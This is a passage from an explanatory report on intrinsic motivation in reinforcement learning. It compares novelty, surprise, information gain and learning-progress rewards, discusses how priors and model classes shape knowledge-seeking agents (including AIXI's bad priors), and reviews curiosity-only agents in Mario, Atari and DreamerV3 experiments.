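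Seeking novelty and seeking surprise can lead to different choices. *Novelty is not surprise* points out that a novelty-seeker will go to a little-visited place even when it is certain how to get there and the transition therefore holds no surprise. The fair coin, by contrast, stays surprising but loses its novelty. After a hundred pulls of lever A, half of them heads, each face has a novelty of about 1 bit, while anything unseen has 6.7 bits. The novelty-seeker therefore abandons the lever that the surprise-seeker would keep pulling forever.

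An agent that seeks novelty does much worse with a television that has many different images. Suppose a building has eight ordinary rooms and a screen that shows one of 50 images at random. An agent that saw all 58 states equally often would spend 50/58 of its time, or 86 per cent, in front of the screen. If the images never repeat, each one is maximally novel, and the agent has no reason to leave. It stays because it can see so many different things there, whether or not it can learn anything from them.

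Visiting all states about equally often can still be useful. In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025) simulated agents in many generated environments. With few exceptions, information gain was the best reward for discovering states and for building an accurate model, and novelty was the best for spreading visits evenly. The researchers argue that spreading visits evenly matters in a changing world, because an agent that explores everything once and then settles in one corner will miss whatever appears later. A combination of the two rewards came close to the best performance on all three measures. But the objective of an agent that seeks only novelty is to keep looking, which it can do without learning.

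### People in a random region

Modirshanechi and colleagues tested whether people get stuck in the same way. Participants moved through a network of 61 images by clicking one of three discs under each image. Three images were goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and participants had to reach a goal five times. Six images formed the path to the goals, two were traps that led back to the start, and the other 50 were the equivalent of a noisy television. From the fourth image on the path, one disc led to one of these 50 at random. At each of the 50, two discs led to another of them at random, and the third always led back to the path.

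The experimenters arranged for everybody to reach the same goal every time, and they varied how much it paid. People had good reason to look for the other goals if theirs paid 2 francs, but not if it paid 4.

Of the 63 people recruited, 57 remained in the analysis. During the first search, before finding any goal, they gradually spent less time in the traps and more in the random region. On the four later searches, people in the 2-franc group searched for just as long each time, although they could in principle have worked out that the region had no structure and lost interest. Some people in the 4-franc group also kept exploring it, with nothing to gain. Poor memory does not obviously explain this, because 30 of the 57 could afterwards draw the whole path from the traps to the last image before the goal.

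The experimenters then fitted four models to the clicks, identical except for the intrinsic reward, which was novelty, surprise, information gain or nothing. The novelty-seeking model fitted most people best, with information gain second. The novelty-seeking model predicted individual clicks correctly more than 40 per cent of the time on the first search and more than 60 per cent on the fifth, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. So randomness did distract people, roughly as a novelty-seeking model would predict.

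That is weaker evidence about pure learners than it may seem. The participants were looking for money, and the lower the value of the goal they had found, the longer they stayed in the random region. Everybody also had to visit the region at least once, because whichever disc a person clicked first at the fourth image became the random one. The winning model has about 30 adjustable parameters, and Modirshanechi and colleagues describe it as a summary of the data that may not reflect how people think. *Novelty is not surprise*, which reached a similar result in an environment with a hidden reward, suggests that seeking uncertainty might be more reasonable for people asked to draw the most accurate map.

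There is also contrary evidence. Hou and colleagues based their method on neuroscience findings that people track how fast they are learning and favour the activities that teach them most. Gruaz and colleagues list experiments in which surprise, information gain, rate of progress or empowerment described people's curiosity, and they suggest that the best strategy may differ between experiments. Modirshanechi and colleagues compare the random region to changing channels or scrolling through videos on social media, where every click brings something the person hasn't seen. That makes it different from a flickering grey screen, which few people would watch for long.

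### Information gain and measures of progress

Information gain leaves out the noise term, so an agent that seeks it may watch random images for a while but has no lasting reason to. Lever A's coin is fair, but if the agent starts out considering every bias equally likely, the first flip has an expected gain of 0.28 bits. After a hundred flips, half of them heads, the expected gain from another flip is about 0.007 bits. The agent watches a television with a thousand images for longer, because there are more frequencies to learn. The dark room offers no information gain once the agent is sure that it is dark.

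Most programs that learn from images can't calculate information gain exactly. Learning progress needs only predictions. It compares how well the agent predicts an observation before and after learning from it:

learning progress = log₂ p_new(e) − log₂ p_old(e)

The first pull of lever B raises the agent's probability for the digit it shows from 1/2 to 1, which is 1 bit of progress. Flipping the coin known to be fair leaves the prediction at 1/2, so progress is zero. A dark room that the agent has already seen also scores zero.

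Learning progress is close but not equal to information gain. When the four-tile robot steps onto tile 1, a payout raises the robot's predicted probability of a payout there from 3/16 to 3/4, which is 2 bits of progress. An empty visit raises its predicted probability of an empty visit from 0.81 to 0.94, which is 0.21 bits. The average is 0.55 bits, compared with an information gain of 0.49. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that for a Bayesian learner, average learning progress always errs by overestimating information gain, provided that each result depends only on the action and on fixed facts about the world. Roughly, this happens because the new prediction is tested on the same observation the agent has just learned from. The excess disappears as the agent becomes certain.

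A learner that judges a subject by its progress so far can also give up too early. Someone learning Finnish from the radio may predict the next word no better after an hour than at the start, so by that measure Finnish looks the same as static. A planner with a hypothesis that the sounds follow rules has a reason to keep listening, just as the planner in the corridor has a reason to take three steps that teach it nothing.

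Schmidhuber's compression progress applies the comparison to everything the agent has ever observed:

compression progress = bits needed to store the history with the old model − bits needed with the new model

Suppose an agent has recorded a thousand digits that alternate between 0 and 1, storing each one separately in 1 bit. When it notices the pattern, it can replace the record with a short rule, and its reward is the number of bits saved, nearly a thousand. Information gain would give it no reward for this, because the agent made no new observation and that measure assumes it draws every conclusion from its evidence immediately. An agent rewarded for saving bits earns nothing from white noise or the dark room.

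Progress can be illusory if the learner forgets. A neural network might forget the kitchen while it trains in the garage, and forget the garage while it trains in the kitchen. Each time it returned to a room, it would improve again and collect a reward, so it could move between the two forever. A measure that tests the network only on its latest observations leaves this incentive in place, but one that tests it on its whole history removes the incentive by subtracting what the network has forgotten.

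### Estimating the measure

An agent rewarded for information gain or learning progress can still run into the noisy-TV problem, because it has to estimate these quantities from limited data, and the estimates can attract it to noise. In theory, the quantities themselves give no lasting reward for noise.

Learning Progress Monitoring, a method by Hou and colleagues, uses two neural networks. One predicts the next observation, and the other predicts how large the first network's error would have been before its latest round of training. The reward is this predicted old error minus the actual new error, both on a logarithmic scale. On random images the two errors are the same on average, so the reward averages about zero. The second network is needed because a comparison with a single earlier prediction can be negative even when the agent has learned something. Hou and colleagues prove that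 the reward tracks information gain, assuming that the noise follows a bell curve and is independent from one observation to the next.

In their simplest test, an image of a handwritten 0 always led to the same image again, and an image of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The new reward fell to zero for both after about 150 training steps. An older method, AMA, estimates how noisy each outcome is and subtracts that from the prediction error. Its reward took about 400 steps to fall to zero, and until then it differed between the random and predictable transitions. AMA ignores noise in theory, but it first has to learn which outcomes are noisy, and in the meantime it can attract an agent to the television.

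A harder test used a simulated car in a valley. The agent had to visit as many of a hundred combinations of position and speed as possible. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and replaced its readings with random numbers.

| Reward based on | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress (Hou and colleagues) | 76.5% | 67.0% |
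| Disagreement between several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Distance from past observations | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise (AMA) | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Prediction error for features the agent can control | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Adding noise hurt learning progress the least, but three of the four rival methods in the table did better than it when there was no noise. Its lead over disagreement in the noisy version is also uncertain, because Hou and colleagues ran each method only five times and the spread for learning progress was 14.6 percentage points, more than twice the gap. In a simulated maze with 2,176 places to visit, learning progress visited the most when one wall flickered (1,434) and when standing still brought up random pictures (1,340). Without noise, a method that rewards distance from past observations did best, with 1,276.

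Disagreement would ignore noise, as information gain does, if it were measured across a full set of hypotheses, but with a handful of neural networks it lost a third of its coverage. This is probably because networks trained on limited data also disagree about noise, so the failure comes from the estimate. A better estimate would not help prediction error, whose coverage fell from 90.9 to 12.8 per cent, because even a perfect estimate would send the agent to the random numbers.

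Elmoznino and colleagues looked for a way to measure progress with less computation. Ordinarily a program has to retrain its model to find out how much it learned from an observation. They instead used an in-context learner, a sequence model that adapts its predictions to the data in its input without changing its weights. To compute their preferred reward, they hide one observation from the model and measure how much worse it predicts all the later ones.

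The experiments used three settings, some tested both with and without noise and others only with it. In one, the agent chose where to measure an unknown function, and readings were very noisy in some squares of a checkerboard layout. Agents trained on surprise went to the noisy squares and ended up knowing less about the function than agents that measured at random. Their knowledge got worse during training even as their reward rose. In another setting, the agent had to crack a colour code, as in the board game Mastermind. Surprise worked almost perfectly in the ordinary game. In a version where one colour scrambled the feedback, it did worse than random guessing, while the two progress-based rewards still worked.

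So random exploration can beat purposeful exploration when the purpose is wrong. An agent that acts at random wastes most of its steps but occasionally makes an informative observation, while an agent that is good at seeking surprise avoids such observations whenever noise is more surprising.

Elmoznino and colleagues also prove that no reward computed from a finite number of the model's predictions equals information gain in every world that involves chance and in which each state depends on the one before. Suppose lever A's coin lies on a table, and each pull turns it over with probability 1/4. An agent that knows this has nothing left to learn. But if you hide one result from it, it predicts the next one less well, because the coin usually stays as it was. The hide-one-observation measure therefore assigns about 0.14 bits to every pull, however long the agent continues. More data won't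 correct this, because the error is in the formula and not in the model's predictions.

If the result of an action doesn't depend on the previous state, as in Mastermind, the error disappears, and over long runs the measure approaches information gain. The model must still predict well in the situations the agent seeks out. Elmoznino and colleagues trained their model on data from random actions, and they identify the mismatch between such data and what a curious agent collects as a primary way these models can fail.

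Belikov (2026) is more pessimistic in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, arguing that all rewards based on information can trap an agent and that the problem probably has no solution on the agent's side. For example, an agent rewarded for prediction error can get stuck on a source of noise, and one rewarded for empowerment can get stuck on a switch with many settings. He proposes changing the environment instead, so that every action uses energy and an agent that never leaves an object loses the ability to control it.

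His examples don't establish the claim for information gain, which runs out wherever there is a finite amount to learn. But that amount can be very large. A printed book of a million random digits contains fixed facts that an agent can learn, unlike a screen that generates fresh digits, which teaches it nothing lasting. An agent that considers all digits equally likely gains 3.3 bits from each one it reads in the book. If nothing else within reach offers more bits per step, it will read to the end. No correction for noise will stop it, because by its own measure it is learning as fast as it can.

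## How do an agent's starting beliefs decide what counts as learning?

An agent that had memorised a book of random digits would gain no information by reading it. Information gain is a change in the agent's beliefs, so calculating it requires the agent's prior and model class as well as the book.

### Three robots and one lever

Suppose three robots can pull a lever that shows 0 or 1 on each pull. All three seek information gain and plan the same way. The fair-coin robot is certain the lever flips a fair coin. The fixed-digit robot thinks the lever either always shows 0 or always shows 1, and considers the two equally likely. The any-bias robot thinks the lever flips a coin that may be biased, and considers every bias equally likely.

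Each robot gives a 1 a probability of 1/2 on its first pull, so each expects 1 bit of surprise. Subtracting the noise gives the expected information gain. For the fair-coin robot the whole bit is noise, so it expects to gain 0 bits. For the fixed-digit robot none of it is noise, so it expects to gain 1 bit. For the any-bias robot, the noise is the entropy of a coin that shows 1 with probability θ, averaged over all values of θ from 0 to 1:

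average noise = −∫ [θ log₂ θ + (1 − θ) log₂ (1 − θ)] dθ = 1 ÷ (2 ln 2) ≈ 0.72 bits

This robot therefore expects to gain about 0.28 bits.

There is a drawer near the lever. All three robots believe that it has an 11 per cent chance of holding a key and is otherwise empty, so opening it has an expected gain of 0.50 bits. If there is time for only one action, the fixed-digit robot pulls the lever and the other two open the drawer. If they have more time and slightly prefer to learn sooner, the fair-coin robot opens the drawer and stops. The fixed-digit robot pulls the lever once, opens the drawer and stops. The any-bias robot opens the drawer and then pulls the lever for ever, because it learns a little more about the bias from each pull. An observer who knew only that the robots sought information gain could not have predicted what each one would do.

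None of these figures depends on how the lever really works. Suppose it flips a fair coin, and the fixed-digit robot pulls it and sees a 0. The robot becomes certain that the lever always shows 0, which is false. By its own measure it has learned 1 bit, and it has no reason to pull again. Or suppose the lever always shows 1. The fair-coin robot can watch a hundred 1s in a row without changing its mind, because it gave every other explanation a probability of zero.

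Aslanides guards against such certainty by requiring his agents to obey Cromwell's rule, which forbids a prior of exactly 0 or 1 for any hypothesis in the model class. With even a tiny prior on "always 1", the agent would have become nearly certain of it over those hundred pulls. But the rule doesn't help with a hypothesis that is missing from the class.

### What a model class leaves out

An agent can't set out to learn a pattern that none of its hypotheses can represent. Suppose the lever shows more 1s when it rains, but none of the three robots has a hypothesis that involves the weather. The any-bias robot will settle on the overall frequency of 1s and expect to learn less and less from each pull, whatever the weather. It can't plan to come back on a rainy day to compare, because each of its hypotheses predicts the same frequency of 1s on rainy and dry days.

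The model class also determines how much the agent can learn from the things it can represent. The robot that had to learn the colours of eight balls could only distinguish red from blue, so it could learn 1 bit from each ball. A robot that distinguishes eight shades, and considers them equally likely, expects to learn 3 bits from the same ball.

Aslanides measured the effect of the model class by running the same information-seeking agent in his ten-by-ten maze 50 times with each of two classes, for 200 steps per run. In the first class, each tile's contents are independent of the others, and the agent visited an average of 98.8 per cent of the reachable tiles. In the second, there is exactly one dispenser and only its location is unknown. With that class, the agent visited an average of 77.2 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points. It had nothing left to learn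 once it found the dispenser, and it moved at random for the rest of the run because Aslanides had programmed the planner to break ties at random.

This agent had no uncertainty left about the tiles it missed, so it hadn't learned badly. But someone who watched only the end of such a run would conclude that pure learners explore at random. In this maze, the choice of model class mattered about as much as the choice between information gain and surprise. A surprise-seeking agent visited 66 per cent of the tiles with the narrow class and 73 per cent with the broad one, although Aslanides suspects that its planner also handled the broad class badly. The broad class also affected his reward-seeking agent, which kept exploring after it had found the only dispenser and earned less reward as a result.

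### A prior that favours short programs

A designer who worries about leaving something out can use the largest class available, the class of all computable environments. It includes levers that respond to the weather and dispensers that move overnight. It also includes Aslanides's example, the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. No emerald examined before Tuesday counts against it. To expect green emeralds after that, an agent needs a prior that favours the simpler hypothesis that emeralds stay green.

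Aslanides and colleagues call the choice of prior a central issue in this kind of reasoning. The usual choice is Solomonoff's universal prior, which Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describes as a belief that simple explanations are more likely to be correct than complex ones. Its formula is

prior of ν = 2^(−K(ν))

where K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity of hypothesis ν, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Each extra bit halves the prior. If the program that turns emeralds blue is ten bits longer than the program that leaves them green, its prior is 1,024 times smaller. No hypothesis in the class has a prior of zero.

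However, the length of a program depends on the programming language. Theorists express this as a choice of universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Suppose a robot has only three hypotheses about the lever: it always shows 0, it always shows 1, or it flips a fair coin. In one language, the program for the fair coin takes 2 bits and each of the others takes 12. After rescaling the priors to add up to 1, the robot is 99.8 per cent sure of the fair coin and expects to gain 0.002 bits of information from its first pull. In another language, the fair coin takes 12 bits and each of the others takes 2. The robot then expects to gain 0.9995 bits from the same pull, even though it still favours shorter programs.

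For an agent that only predicts, the language matters less than this suggests. If the lever always shows 1, each pull doubles the odds of "always 1" against "fair coin", so ten pulls make up for a difference of ten bits. By the invariance theorem, changing the language changes K by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. This implies that when an agent uses the universal prior to predict a computable sequence with no randomness, changing the language changes the number of mistakes only by a constant, though that constant can be large.

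But a predictor sees those ten results whatever it believes. An agent has to choose to pull the lever, and if it expects to learn only 0.002 bits by doing so, it may never pull it, because it may always have other actions it expects to learn more from.

### Two bad priors for a reward-seeker

Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI, the reward-seeking agent that plans with a universal prior. They construct universal priors that make AIXI behave very badly, even though each assigns every computable environment a nonzero probability.

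The indifference prior applies to an agent that lives for a fixed number of steps, m. For an agent with two actions, Leike and Hutter define a language in which every program begins with m bits, one for each step of the agent's life. Where a bit is 1, the program swaps the two actions at that step. All strings of m bits have the same prior probability, so at every step the agent considers its actions equally likely to be swapped or not. It therefore expects the same observations and rewards whatever it does, and its behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. Leike and Hutter consider this language unnatural, since it has no program of m bits or fewer, and the result fails if the agent lives longer than m steps.

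The dogmatic prior makes AIXI stick to whatever computable policy someone else picks, such as walking in circles. The prior gives a little weight to the agent's ordinary beliefs and nearly all the rest to a second hypothesis. This hypothesis makes the same predictions as the ordinary beliefs as long as the agent follows the policy. After the first departure, it predicts zero reward forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell.

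Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and the ordinary beliefs have about 1 per cent of the weight. If the agent departs from the policy, it earns nothing in hell and at most 1 per step otherwise, so its expected reward is at most about 0.01 per step. It follows the policy as long as it expects to earn more than that by doing so. While it follows the policy, both sets of beliefs predict the same observations, so their weights never change.

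In a task that rewards guessing the next bit of a sequence, a dogmatic prior can therefore keep AIXI following a policy that gets every third bit right, while guessing at random would get half right. This result fails if the agent looks only one step ahead, because the threat of hell then cannot deter it. It also fails for a class of worlds in which the agent can always get back to where it was, provided that its horizon grows without limit.

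Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural language, so we can't rule out such priors by requiring one. Leike and Hutter report that Markus Müller tried to derive one from the probability that one machine simulates another, but that the distribution he was looking for does not exist. They also consider requiring short translators to and from some reference language. This doesn't exclude the dogmatic prior when the policy is simple. With 1 per cent of the weight on the ordinary beliefs, a translator of about seven bits is enough to run ordinary programs on the dogmatic machine. Somebody also still has to choose the reference language. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory", dependent on the choice of machine.

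Aslanides's software, AIXIjs, includes a small demonstration of a dogmatic prior. The agent is in a maze without traps, but it begins 99 per cent sure that the squares next to it are traps. This belief keeps it from stepping onto any of them, so it never collects the data that would show they are harmless.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends extra exploration as a remedy, as do Leike and Hutter, who propose a component similar to a knowledge-seeking agent. So it matters whether an agent that only seeks knowledge is immune to these priors.

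### The same priors without reward

Leike and Hutter prove their results for agents that seek reward. The following application to a pure learner is this report's own reasoning, not a published result.

Under the indifference prior, an agent that only seeks to learn also expects every action to be equally informative for the first m steps. Suppose a robot has two buttons. One works a lever that flips a fair coin, and the other works a lever that always shows the same unknown digit. Before every press, a hidden coin toss decides which button works which lever. The robot then expects to gain about 0.19 bits of information about the digit from either button, so it has no reason to prefer one. Under the indifference prior, choosing a different action during those m steps only changes which hypotheses predict which observations, and the expected fall in entropy stays the same.

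So the objection about random exploration holds for this agent. It may still learn a lot, but it believes that its choices make no difference to what it will see, so planning doesn't help it and wouldn't help under any other way of scoring the observations.

The dogmatic prior is different, because the threat of zero reward does not deter a pure learner. The learner's doubt about the threat also gives it a reason to test the threat. Obeying can't reveal whether the threat is real, but disobeying once might. If the agent is 99 per cent sure of the threat, it can expect to gain 0.08 bits, the entropy of that belief, from a decisive test. In the AIXIjs maze, a pure learner that has nothing to learn by standing still would step onto a neighbouring square and discover that it is harmless.

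A real trap, however, would also prevent the agent from learning anything else, and hell in Leike and Hutter's construction looks the same at every step. So a pure learner that plans ahead has its own reason to be afraid. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, and H(p) the entropy of that belief. Let M be what the agent expects to learn in the rest of its life if it departs from the policy and the threat turns out to be empty, and L what it expects to learn if it obeys throughout. If a single departure settles the matter, the agent should test the threat when

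H(p) + (1 − p) × M > L

With p at 99 per cent and M at 10 bits, the left side is about 0.18 bits. The agent obeys if the safe routine still yields half a bit, but takes the risk once the routine yields less than 0.18 bits.

A dispenser can give the same reward every day, so fear can keep a reward-seeker next to it for life. A routine with a finite amount to teach offers a learner less and less, until the feared alternative becomes the better option. A pure learner therefore abandons a routine like "stand still" almost at once. This fits the theorem that information-seeking agents learn to predict the results of actions they don't take. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that a reward-seeker's prior bias, by contrast, can last indefinitely.

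A dogmatic prior can still keep a pure learner in a prescribed routine, but only if the agent believes that leaving the routine would almost certainly stop it learning, and the routine keeps teaching it something. An agent with a fixed lifespan can make only so many observations, which limits M. A designer can therefore set p so close to 1 that the left side falls below whatever amount of learning the routine still offers. If the book of random digits was long enough, an agent could read it until it died because it was almost certain that looking up would put it in a dark room forever.

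If p is exactly 1, or every world in the model class contains the threat, the left side is zero and the agent never has a reason to test its belief. If the threat is real, an agent that tests its belief is trapped for good and learns only that the belief was correct.

### How objective is knowledge?

One reason Aslanides gives for studying knowledge-seeking agents, citing Orseau, is that "up to a choice of model class and prior, 'knowledge' is an objective quantity". This is correct, because two agents with the same model class, prior and past observations must agree exactly on how many bits the next observation is worth. Neither agent needs anyone to supply rewards.

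Orseau objected to AIXI because a teacher has to define its rewards, but a pure learner also depends on somebody or something to supply its prior. A designer who wants a robot to study the seabed can make it uncertain about the seabed and nearly certain about everything else. The robot will then go to the seabed as reliably as if it were rewarded for going. The prior's influence is temporary, though, because the robot will leave when it has learned what it can, whereas a reward for staying could keep it there.

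The prior also affects whether a pure learner's choice of subject is arbitrary. The fixed-digit robot has a good reason to choose the lever over the drawer, so the choice is not arbitrary relative to its beliefs. But information gain gives no basis for choosing one prior over another, and using the universal prior only replaces that choice with the choice of a programming language. Anyone who thinks the robot's subject is better than the alternatives, and not just relative to its beliefs, has to defend its starting beliefs (which for a language model come largely from human text) or argue that some truths matter more than others.

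## What have agents trained on curiosity alone done?

The robots in the earlier examples had few enough hypotheses to list, but an agent that learns a video game from the screen has only an implicit prior, set by the design and starting values of its neural networks. Researchers study what curiosity alone leads such an agent to do by giving it an intrinsic reward and withholding the game's score.

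### Mario without a score

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, rewarded an agent for prediction error but changed what it had to predict. They imagine an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. If the agent were rewarded for errors in predicting the image, the leaves would hold its attention as a noisy TV does, even though the leaves and the agent have no effect on each other.

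To leave such things out, Pathak and colleagues trained two networks together. The first receives two successive images and works out which action the agent took between them. It does this by summarising each image as 288 numbers, called features. Leaves give no clue about the action, so nothing in the training pushes the network to record them. The second network takes the current features and the chosen action and predicts the next features. Its error is the reward:

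intrinsic reward = (η ÷ 2) × ‖predicted features − actual features‖²

η sets the scale, and the double bars stand for the distance between the two lists of numbers. Another network, the policy, chooses the actions, and training makes it more likely to repeat those that led to high rewards. Unlike the planners, it doesn't search through possible futures, so it has to come across something surprising before it can learn to return to it.

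This reward measures a filtered version of surprise, not learning. But where the world is predictable, the error shrinks as the second network improves, so the reward is highest where the agent hasn't yet learned.

The first test was a maze of nine rooms from the game Doom. The curious agent learned to walk along corridors, and on many occasions it crossed the whole map within an episode of 2,100 steps. Even by the shortest route, the farthest rooms were more than 250 steps away. An agent that acted at random often got stuck against a wall. Pathak and colleagues illustrate the difference with maps of a few episodes and report no averages. The maps show that the curious agent covered much of the maze, but an agent could also do this by habit, such as walking forward and turning at walls.

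In Super Mario Bros., the agent crossed more than 30 per cent of the first level and learned to kill or dodge enemies without any reward from the game. It was stopped by a pit 38 per cent of the way through, which takes a specific sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross. The agent fell in and died, so it never saw any sign that the level continued. A planner that hypothesised that the level continued would have had a reason to keep trying.

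Shah tests for purpose by looking at what an agent does in new circumstances. Pathak and colleagues ran an experiment close to this test. They moved the policy trained on Level 1, where it covered an average distance of 711, to two other levels and ran it there both unchanged and after more training on the curiosity reward.

| | Distance on Level 2 | Distance on Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 policy, unchanged | 32 | 319 |
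| Level 1 policy, trained further on the new level | 466 | 98 |
| New policy, trained only on the new level for as long | 400 | 12 |
| New policy, trained only on the new level for longer | 456 | 42 |

On Level 3, the unchanged policy got much further than policies trained there from scratch, so it had learned more than a list of moves for Level 1. On Level 2, which is set at night, it got almost nowhere. An observer who expected it to look for whatever it couldn't yet predict would have wrongly expected it to keep exploring in the dark. Once training stops, a policy can't respond to the reward, and in this respect it is like the noughts-and-crosses program that looks up its moves in a table. With more training the policy soon did well on Level 2, so if anything here has a purpose, it is the policy and its training process together.

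More training on Level 3 made the policy worse. Pathak and colleagues explain that the agent reached a point it couldn't pass and had already learned the part of the level before it, so it earned almost no reward and its policy slowly degenerated. They compare this to boredom. The same would happen to a pure learner with nothing left to learn within reach, so the decline is weak evidence that such an agent can't behave purposefully.

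### Fifty-four environments

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, repeated the experiment on a much larger scale. Their 54 environments were 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a version of Pong with an agent on both sides, two simulated robots and two mazes. They withheld the score and the signal that an episode has ended.

The second omission matters because the signal can carry information about the game's rewards. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Burda and colleagues point out that an agent can score highly in this game when its only reward is one point for every step it stays alive. If death ends the rewards, an agent learns to survive from almost any positive reward, even one unrelated to curiosity. In the 2017 Mario experiment, an agent that fell into the pit received no further rewards.

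Burda and colleagues treated death as an event that sent the agent back to the start, where its life continued. They found that agents still avoided dying, because it returned them to an area they could already predict. For example, suppose an agent at the edge of the explored area receives 1 unit of surprise per step, and each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 1 per cent. Staying alive is then worth 100 units. If death ends everything, an agent that dies loses all 100. If death sends it back to a familiar start, 50 steps with no surprise from the edge, it can return and collect about 60.5 units, so it loses 39.5. The agent might do better to die if death led somewhere new.

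They also compared four ways of describing the image to the prediction network. Raw images worked badly in every environment. The features from the 2017 method worked well and, to the researchers' surprise, so did the output of an untrained network with random connections.

Curious agents outscored a random player in 75 per cent of the Atari games with the 2017 features and in 70 per cent with random features. For most of the training period, the figures were about 71 and 67 per cent. Random play is a weak baseline, but in some games the curious agents' scores were comparable to those of agents trained on the score itself. In other games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents did badly, sometimes scoring less than a random player.

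With 2,048 copies of the game running in parallel, the agent playing Mario got much further than before. It discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. A simulated robot with one paddle and two balls learned to intercept and hit the balls, and a four-legged one developed a movement that resembled walking.

In Pong, the curious agent's games grew longer while its score levelled off. Burda and colleagues conclude that the agent was maximising bounces of the ball rather than points. When curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies eventually became so long that the program running the game broke down. The background began to change colour at random, and the paddles stopped responding.

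### The environment-design explanation

Burda and colleagues suggest that an agent can clear eleven levels without trying to win, because game designers are good at leading players through a task by always having something new ahead of them. In Mario, the new scenery lies in the same direction as the end of the level. In Breakout, every brick the agent knocks out leaves a less familiar pattern, and running out of lives restores the full wall, which the agent has seen many times. An agent that seeks only surprise will therefore make progress and avoid dying, even though neither is its goal.

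We can distinguish between the two explanations by looking at cases where seeking surprise doesn't lead to success. In Pong, a player who wants to win should end the rally, but the curious agents kept it going. The usual task for the four-legged robot rewards distance along a track, but the curious robot was free to walk in any direction. The poor scores in Atlantis and Ice Hockey also suggest that the agents weren't trying to win. On this point, the environment-design explanation is better.

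The agents' behavior depended both on the reward, which led them to seek surprise, and on the game, which determined where the surprises were. The game alone doesn't explain how well they did, because the random player faced the same scenery and the same deaths and did worse in most of the games.

Pathak and colleagues tested whether a network trained on any reward at all would develop persistent habits that look like exploration. They replaced the curiosity reward with random numbers drawn from several distributions, and none of the resulting agents reached the goal. But they ran this check only in the Doom maze with an added reward for reaching a distant room, so we can't tell from it how such agents behave when there is no task.

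A stronger test would make dying more surprising than making progress. If every death led to a new screen and the path to the exit always showed the same one, an agent that seeks surprise should learn to die. None of the games that Burda and colleagues describe works this way. However, they did add a noisy TV to a maze that also rewarded agents for reaching the far room, and the agents then took drastically longer to learn the route.

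The maze result meets Shah's test if we apply the test to the policy and its training together. The researchers had fixed the objective beforehand, the television was a new circumstance, and it distracted the agents, as the objective would lead us to expect. These agents also had a task, however, so the result shows purpose in agents that seek surprise and have a second goal. The Pong agents had no second goal, and their result is hard to explain by anything except the reward, but the researchers worked out their explanation after seeing it. The Mario levels and Atari scores are weaker evidence, because the agents got a long way in worlds laid out to lead players onwards.

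### Twenty-four intrinsic rewards

A game's score is a poor measure of what a curious agent has learned if the game's layout helps determine the score. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) instead examines the agent's world model, comparing 24 intrinsic rewards in three families. Curiosity rewards depend on prediction error, disagreement between models or similar quantities. Entropy rewards favour states the agent has seldom visited, much as novelty rewards do. Competence rewards include empowerment and "skill discovery", which favours behaviours an observer could tell apart by their results.

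All 24 use the same kind of agent, DreamerV3, which learns a world model and uses it to generate imagined sequences of 15 steps. The exploration policy learns from the intrinsic rewards it would earn on those sequences, so the agent can learn to head for a place because of what it expects there. This makes it closer to the planners in the theory than the agents of 2017 and 2018 were. The researchers prevented the rewards from altering the world model directly, so a reward can affect the model only through the experiences it leads the agent to collect.

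The researchers gave the agents little built-in knowledge of the environments, so the agents have to learn how each world works from experience. The agents share a network design and settings that had worked on many other tasks. The researchers also varied how the model represents what it observes. One version reconstructs the observation itself, and the other two use only compressed summaries.

Researchers test how good a model is by training a new policy for some task entirely inside it, then running that policy in the real environment. They compare the result with that of an agent trained on the task's own reward, and with the result from a model learned from random actions.

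On 25 tasks that involve controlling a simulated body from readings of its position and movement, agents using many of the intrinsic rewards matched the task-trained agent after a million steps of exploration. In Craftax, a game in which the agent gathers materials and crafts tools, the best agent reached only 51 per cent of the task-trained agent's score after five million steps. Many entropy and competence rewards that had beaten random actions on the body-control tasks did no better than random actions in Craftax. An intrinsic reward can therefore direct an agent's exploration for millions of steps and leave it with a model no more useful than one learned from random actions.

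Curiosity was the strongest family overall, but the ranking of individual rewards is less tidy. The researchers also averaged each reward's gain over nine settings:

| Reward | Family | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity of states, using learned prototypes (Proto-RL) | Entropy | 25.8% |
| Recent novelty × lifelong novelty (Never Give Up) | Curiosity | 23.8% |
| Error in predicting a random network's output (RND) | Curiosity | 20.1% |
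| Disagreement between models | Curiosity | 19.8% |
| Plain prediction error | Curiosity | 17.7% |
| Prediction error with the 2017 features | Curiosity | 12.8% |

The 2017 features did worse than plain prediction error, probably because DreamerV3's world model already provides a good summary of each image. Disagreement, which approximates information gain, did only slightly better than plain prediction error. The theory predicts a small gap if these environments contain little noise.

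Never Give Up had the clearest success in Craftax. The researchers kept the agent's world model and past experience, gave it a new policy, and trained it on the game's own task for 500,000 steps. It scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent trained from scratch, which needed about 3.1 million steps to reach 15.8. Keller and colleagues suggest that the method's memory for recent events helps in a game where one achievement depends on several earlier ones.

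These results support the theoretical claim that directed exploration can teach an agent more than random actions do, but they do not test whether the agent behaves purposefully. An agent might collect the same useful experience through fixed habits, and the scores do not measure whether it would change course if what it had yet to learn were somewhere else.

### A fish that cannot move

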